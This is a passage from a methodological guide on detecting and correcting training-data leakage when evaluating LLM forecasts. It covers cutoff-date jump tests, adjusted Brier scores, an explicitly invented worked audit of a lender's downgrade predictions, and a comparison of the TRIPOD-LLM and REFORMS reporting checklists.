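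This is a large effect, and several checks support it. The jump was 0.087 with a 60-day window and 0.061 with a 120-day one. On clean questions, GPT-5.5's advantage declined by only 0.0015 a month, and allowing for that decline reduces the jump to 0.074. The earlier test may have found only 0.034 because its controls could have memorised the same outcomes, so subtracting their scores removed part of the effect.

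The evidence that GPT-5.5's performance changed at its cutoff is fairly good, but the size of the change is uncertain. Only 60 of the 399 questions resolved before the cutoff. There was also a significant jump of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, which is not a cutoff date, and such false jumps reached 0.048 in size across all the checks. The comparison is between a backtest and live forecasts made with different prompts. A check on DeepSeek-V3.1 found no significant jump from this difference at the same date, but its confidence interval ran from −0.019 to 0.328. Harm to later forecasts can also enlarge a jump, so 0.078 is not an estimate of the inflation on each question.

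#### Dated programming problems

A test that usually finds no leakage is more credible if it can detect leakage where other evidence indicates it exists. Zhang and Stadie used LiveCodeBench, where earlier research had documented contamination. It contains 1,055 programming problems, dated by contest. The controls were models whose cutoffs fell after all or nearly all of the problems.

The success rate of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o jumped by 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's jumped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the other five dates tested. GPT-4o's result held when problems were grouped by difficulty, but Claude's jump fell to 7.9 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. GPT-4o's jump was significant only with windows of at least 160 days on each side of the cutoff, though its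 size barely changed with narrower windows.

Four models with cutoffs in 2024 did not show the same pattern. Two had almost no jump, and a third had significant jumps only at dates other than its own cutoff. The fourth, GPT-5, had a jump of −11.9 points because the controls improved more than it did on the later problems. Leakage can't be estimated when the control fails this badly.

### Reporting an adjusted score

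If the lender has a credible estimate of inflation over all its old records, it can correct the average score:

adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + estimated inflation.

If a lower score is better, the lender adds the estimated inflation to the measured score. With a measured score of 0.070 and an estimated inflation of 0.006, the adjusted score is 0.076, and the advantage over the flat forecast shrinks from 0.020 to 0.014. For measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, the lender subtracts the inflation instead.

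The estimate's confidence interval of −0.002 to 0.014 gives a range of 0.068 to 0.084 for the adjusted score. This range ignores the uncertainty in the measured score. To include that uncertainty, the lender should resample the records and repeat the whole calculation each time, including the measured score and the flat forecast.

The range also assumes a perfectly matched control. Opoku and Banahene face a similar problem when they compare original and rewritten questions. Before seeing the results, they choose values for the maximum mismatch, ρ. They then widen the interval by ρ at both ends and show how the conclusion changes with each value. If the lender allows a mismatch of 0.003, the adjusted score could lie between 0.065 and 0.087, and the model would still beat the flat forecast's 0.090. With a mismatch above 0.006, the range would include 0.090, and the lender could no longer say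 that the model beats the flat forecast.

The lender might report the result like this:

> The measured Brier score was 0.070. Leakage improved it by an estimated 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.014), so the adjusted score is 0.076. This estimate assumes that the control's performance without leakage changed by the same amount as the tested model's. The smallest detectable improvement from leakage was 0.011.

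An adjusted score corrects only the average. It does not show which forecasts relied on memory, so the lender cannot use it to correct individual probabilities or rank firms.

In several cases the lender should not adjust the score at all:

- It has only a jump at the cutoff. The jump describes records near that date, and the lender should report it separately.
- It has only a paraphrase test, which gives no estimate of inflation.
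- The control fails its checks, or two reasonable controls give very different answers. The lender should then report the measured score and say that the inflation is unknown.
- The estimate is significantly negative. Adding it would make the model look better because of what is probably a bad control.

If the test finds "no significant inflation", the lender should report the confidence interval and the smallest detectable effect rather than present the measured score as clean. Forecasts registered before the outcomes occurred need no adjustment for leakage.

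## A worked audit, from set-up to verdict

Suppose the lender carries out the whole audit in mid-December 2026. The results here are all invented, but a real lender would make the same calculations.

The lender is testing a hosted model released in October 2025. The lender has 1,000 call transcripts from autumn 2019, and agencies downgraded 100 of the firms within twelve months. It has also found 500 transcripts from November 2025, with 50 downgrades. These are clean records because the calls took place after the model's release and their twelve months are over. A flat forecast of 0.1 scores 0.090 on both sets.

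Before sending anything, the lender writes down the prompt, the scoring rule, the tests and what it will do about each possible result. It also counts the press articles about each firm in the year before its call and labels the top fifth "well known". It excludes later articles because a downgrade attracts coverage. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in FinCon, a trading system whose developers considered only shares with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined.

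### The order of the tests

The lender starts with cheap checks that could make the rest unnecessary or worthless:

| Step | Requests | Result that would change the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the clean records | 0 | At least 575, enough to test the model on those alone |
| 2. Ask for today's news, with search off and on | 120 | A correct answer or a tool call with search off |
| 3. Check the payloads and train the small model | 0 | Information from after the call |
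| 4. Run recall probes | 2,160 | Correct answers for all kinds of firm |
| 5. Forecast all 1,500 records and save the reasoning summaries | 1,500 | True later facts in the summaries |
| 6. Change the dates on old transcripts | 1,600 | Forecasts that rise mainly for one industry |
| 7. Compare old and clean records | 0 | A difference too large to be chance |

The lender has 500 clean records, 75 fewer than it needs, so it continues. It runs the search test next because a hidden search would invalidate every later result. It then corrects the payloads before paying to send them.

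The lender runs the recall probes before the forecasts because a probe is a few dozen words long, compared with several thousand for a transcript. If the probes showed that the model could recall downgrades of all kinds of firm, the lender could abandon the old calls without sending the model any of the transcripts.

### How many records each test needs

A recall probe gives a convincing success only if the agency really downgraded the firm, since "no" is an easy guess for the others. If none of *n* probes on downgraded firms succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* solves

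(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 probes, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of probes gives almost the same answer.

Using only the 100 downgrades in the old records would give a bound of 3%. A probe doesn't need a transcript, so the lender adds other firms that the agency downgraded in the same year, until it has 60 well-known firms and 300 others. It asks the model about each firm in three wordings but counts each firm as one probe, because the three answers are not independent. It also asks about 360 firms that kept their ratings, to measure how often the model reports a downgrade that never happened.

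For the comparison in step 7, the lender matches each of the 400 clean calls by less well-known firms with a similar old call. Brier scores on single records have a standard deviation of about 0.20, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

0.20 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 0.014.

The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 times that, or about 0.04, which is four times the 0.01 by which a skilled model might beat the flat forecast.

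The lender can detect smaller differences by comparing how much the model improves on the flat forecast for each record. This improvement has a standard deviation of about 0.086, which reduces the smallest detectable difference to 0.017. Detecting inflation of 0.005 would take about 4,600 records on each side. The lender therefore knows before it starts that step 7 can reveal severe leakage but cannot show that the score is free of leakage.

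### Results of the early checks

With search off, the model gets none of the 60 news questions right, and the usage records show no tool calls. With search on, it gets 58 right, and the records show a search for every response.

The payload check finds a problem. The small model can partly predict downgrades from the date when the supplier last modified each transcript file (AUROC 0.71). The lender opens the recently modified files and finds that the supplier added notes about later rating changes to 14 transcripts. The lender replaces every transcript with the earliest saved copy and repeats the check, and the AUROC falls to 0.52.

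In the recall probes, the model gives the correct downgrade month for 33 of the 60 well-known firms and for none of the other 300. It reports a downgrade for only 4 of the 360 firms that had none, so guessing cannot explain the 33 correct answers.

### When the probes and the traces disagree

After the forecasts, the lender reads the reasoning summaries for the 1,000 old calls and finds that none contains a true fact from after the call. The probes show that the model had memorised many of the outcomes, but an auditor with only the summaries might think it had forecast without using memory.

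The probes take precedence, because clean summaries are not evidence that a model has no memory. The lender still needs to know whether the memory affected the forecasts, so it splits the scores by how well known the firms were:

| Records | Number | Brier score | Improvement on flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All old calls | 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.017 |
| Old, well-known firms | 200 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
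| Old, other firms | 800 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| All clean calls | 500 | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| Clean, well-known firms | 100 | 0.077 | 0.013 |
| Clean, other firms | 400 | 0.082 | 0.008 |

The model's improvement on well-known firms is 0.032 larger on the old calls than on the clean ones (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.060). If these firms were simply easier to forecast, the improvement would be similar on both sets. Fresher background knowledge could explain part of the difference, but the difference and the successful probes together make memory the most likely cause.

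The backtest includes 20 downgrades of well-known firms, and the model recalled 11 of them in the probes. Its forecasts averaged about 0.68 for those 11 firms and about 0.15 for the other nine. The 11 records account for 46% of the model's total improvement over the flat forecast on all 1,000 calls.

The lender reports all 200 well-known firms separately and recomputes its main result from the other 800, for which the improvement is 0.010, with a confidence interval of 0.004 to 0.016. It should not delete only the 11 firms on which probes succeeded. A probe can succeed only on a downgraded firm, so this would remove only downgrades, leaving 9 among the remaining 189 well-known firms.

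Research data also support this kind of split. In Gao and colleagues' capital-spending data, the model showed little or no recall (LAP below 0.2) on 96.3% of records, while 2.1% had a LAP above 0.5. An average over all records would hide that small group. Recall also predicted spending among firms with higher average LAP, but not detectably among the rest.

### How much leakage could remain

The lender can now estimate how much the remaining 800 scores might owe to memory. If the model could recall 1% of their 80 downgrades, the upper bound from the probes, that would be 0.8 of a firm. Perfect recall of a downgrade saves at most 0.81 compared with the flat forecast, so the effect on the average is at most

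0.8 × 0.81 / 800 ≈ 0.0008.

The probes do not cover evidence leakage, so the lender changes the dates. Moving the supposed date from October 2016 to October 2019 raises the forecasts for the group's 40 travel firms by 0.012 more than for the others. The confidence interval runs from −0.008 to 0.032. To see what the upper end would mean, suppose the honest forecast for these firms was 0.15 and agencies downgraded half of them. Raising each forecast by 0.032 would then save

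2 × 0.032 × (0.50 − 0.15) − 0.032² ≈ 0.021

per travel firm, or about 0.001 when averaged over all 800.

Both amounts are small beside an improvement of 0.010. Neither, however, covers outcomes that the model uses and cannot state, or later knowledge about other industries. The comparison with clean records covers both in principle, but it is too imprecise. The 400 matched old calls improve on the flat forecast by 0.011 and the clean ones by 0.008. The difference of 0.003 has a confidence interval of −0.009 to 0.015, and recency could explain part of any difference. The lender has no control that is both free of the 2019 outcomes and capable enough, so it does not adjust the score.

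Its verdict might read:

On 500 calls held after the model's release, the model scored 0.081, against 0.090 for a flat forecast, an improvement of 0.009 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.017). The interval should probably be wider, because all 500 calls come from one month. On 800 calls from 2019 by less well-known firms, the model scored 0.080. It recalled none of 300 downgrades of such firms, which puts the rate of stated recall below about 1%, but we cannot rule out that unstated memory produced the whole improvement on the 2019 calls. We do not count the 200 well-known firms, because the model could state many of their outcomes.

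This is weak evidence of skill, and it applies only to the model tested. But it is much more useful than the original figure of 0.073, which would have made the model look almost twice as good as it did on the clean calls.

### What each combination of results supports

Other lenders will get other combinations. The table gives the strongest statement that each one supports:

| Results | Strongest statement |
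|---|---|
| A search ran, or a payload contained later information | None about forecasting; correct the set-up and rerun |
| Tools off and payloads checked, but no test for memory | "We found no sign that the model reached outside sources during the requests." |
| Probes succeed for all kinds of firm | "The model can state many of these outcomes, so its score is not evidence of skill." |
| Probes succeed for one group only, and traces are clean | "We exclude the exposed group. For the rest, we found no recall above the stated bound." |
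| Probes fail, but some traces contain later facts | "The model brought up later facts in at least this many forecasts. We do not know how much they improved the score." |
| Probes fail and traces are clean, but there is no usable control | "We found no recall above the stated bound. The inflation is unknown." |
| Probes fail, traces are clean, and a control passes its checks | The adjusted score, with its interval and the assumption behind it |
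| Tools off, payloads checked, and every call held after the model's release | "The model could not have learned these outcomes in training." |

The fourth statement applies only if the lender chose the groups before seeing the scores. Otherwise, the lender could have tried different splits until one gave a flattering result.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Each requirement on its checklist is pass or fail, and a result that fails any of them counts only as a stress test or a proof of concept. One requirement is that the test period start after the latest date in any of the training data, including fine-tuning data. The 2019 calls would fail it. Excluding them would have changed the lender's verdict little, since it rests mainly on the 2025 calls, but the lender would not have learned which firms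 the model had memorized information about.

Kong and colleagues anticipate the objection that smaller research groups lack the resources to get the data for a valid test, and reply that these groups should narrow the claim rather than relax the requirements. The table applies this principle in smaller steps.

### What the report must contain

An outsider should be able to check each part of the verdict. If they resend a payload and get a different forecast, the cause might be random variation, a changed model or a changed input. Ren and colleagues therefore want the record to include the model version, prompt template and sampling settings. The lender also needs to store the payloads, the usage records, the request dates and the wording of every probe.

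The audit should record the model and the test period together, because a reader cannot apply one model's cutoff to another. Xu and colleagues give the example of *CryptoTrade*, a paper on a trading system, which explains GPT-3.5's cutoff but also reports experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The report should also list every prompt the lender tried, including those it rejected. Suppose the lender tries twelve equally good prompts on the 800 old calls, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.003. The best prompt would beat the average by about 0.005 by chance, which is half the improvement the lender wants to report. Scores from similar prompts are usually correlated, so the real effect would be smaller. The lender can avoid this bias by using separate transcripts to choose the prompt.

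Repeated runs of one prompt do not answer this question. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 75 papers with trading tests and found 23 that reported a number of trials. Thirteen of those papers counted repeated runs with different random seeds, not the alternatives the researchers had tried.

### What published guidelines leave out

Two general checklists cover part of this list. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has 19 main items for health research. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) has 32 items for any science that uses machine learning.

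| What the lender's report needs | TRIPOD-LLM | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID, end of training data and release date | Name, version and last training date | Description of the models the researchers trained |
| Date of every request | Date of use, for closed models | Not required |
| Prompt, settings and rejected versions | Prompts, settings and how the researchers selected prompts | How the researchers selected and tuned models |
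| Exact payloads and their hashes | Whether data and code are available | Data, code and a script to reproduce the results |
| Source and date of each input | Dates of the oldest and newest text | Why each input is legitimate |
| Tool settings and usage records | Not required | Not required |
| Excluded records and reasons | Required | Required |
| Probe wording, results and upper bound | Not required | Not required |
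| Number of traces with later facts | Not required | Not required |
| Smallest detectable inflation | Not required | Uncertainty of scores, but not of leakage |

The gaps partly reflect how the checklists define leakage. The TRIPOD-LLM glossary limits it to the use of test data in training or fine-tuning, which leaves out news reports about the downgrades. REFORMS defines it more broadly, but its definition concerns a false link between the inputs and the outcome, and a memorised outcome is in the model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that proprietary models are a grey area for their checklist and that these models can change without adequate notice.

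Researchers can also complete the TRIPOD-LLM checklist without giving the information a reader needs. For an existing model, they may state that the developer has not published a detail, which is fair to them but leaves the risk of leakage unresolved. Gallifant and colleagues say that the checklist does not appraise the quality of a study.

The checklists written for finance come closer. Kong and colleagues ask for stored prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs and the time of each decision, and for how often a model's explanations refer to later information. They also ask for a test that swaps one company's name for another's and checks that facts about the first do not carry over. Xu and colleagues add a table of every model and test period, with the results and limits of any recall probes. Neither group asks for the smallest inflation the tests could have detected, so a study could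 meet both sets of requirements with a probe of ten firms.

Researchers often omit even the basic items. Xu and colleagues found nothing about model memory in 11 of the 16 trading studies to which the question applied. Zhang could not tell whether the test period came after the model's cutoff in 29 of the 75 papers he audited, and in another 22 it did not. Of these 51 papers, 50 used none of the three controls he looked for: a test after the cutoff, a live test or a model trained only on earlier text. Both samples are selective, and language models coded the papers in Zhang's audit, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. The problem extends beyond finance. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that many left out details of the model and prompts.
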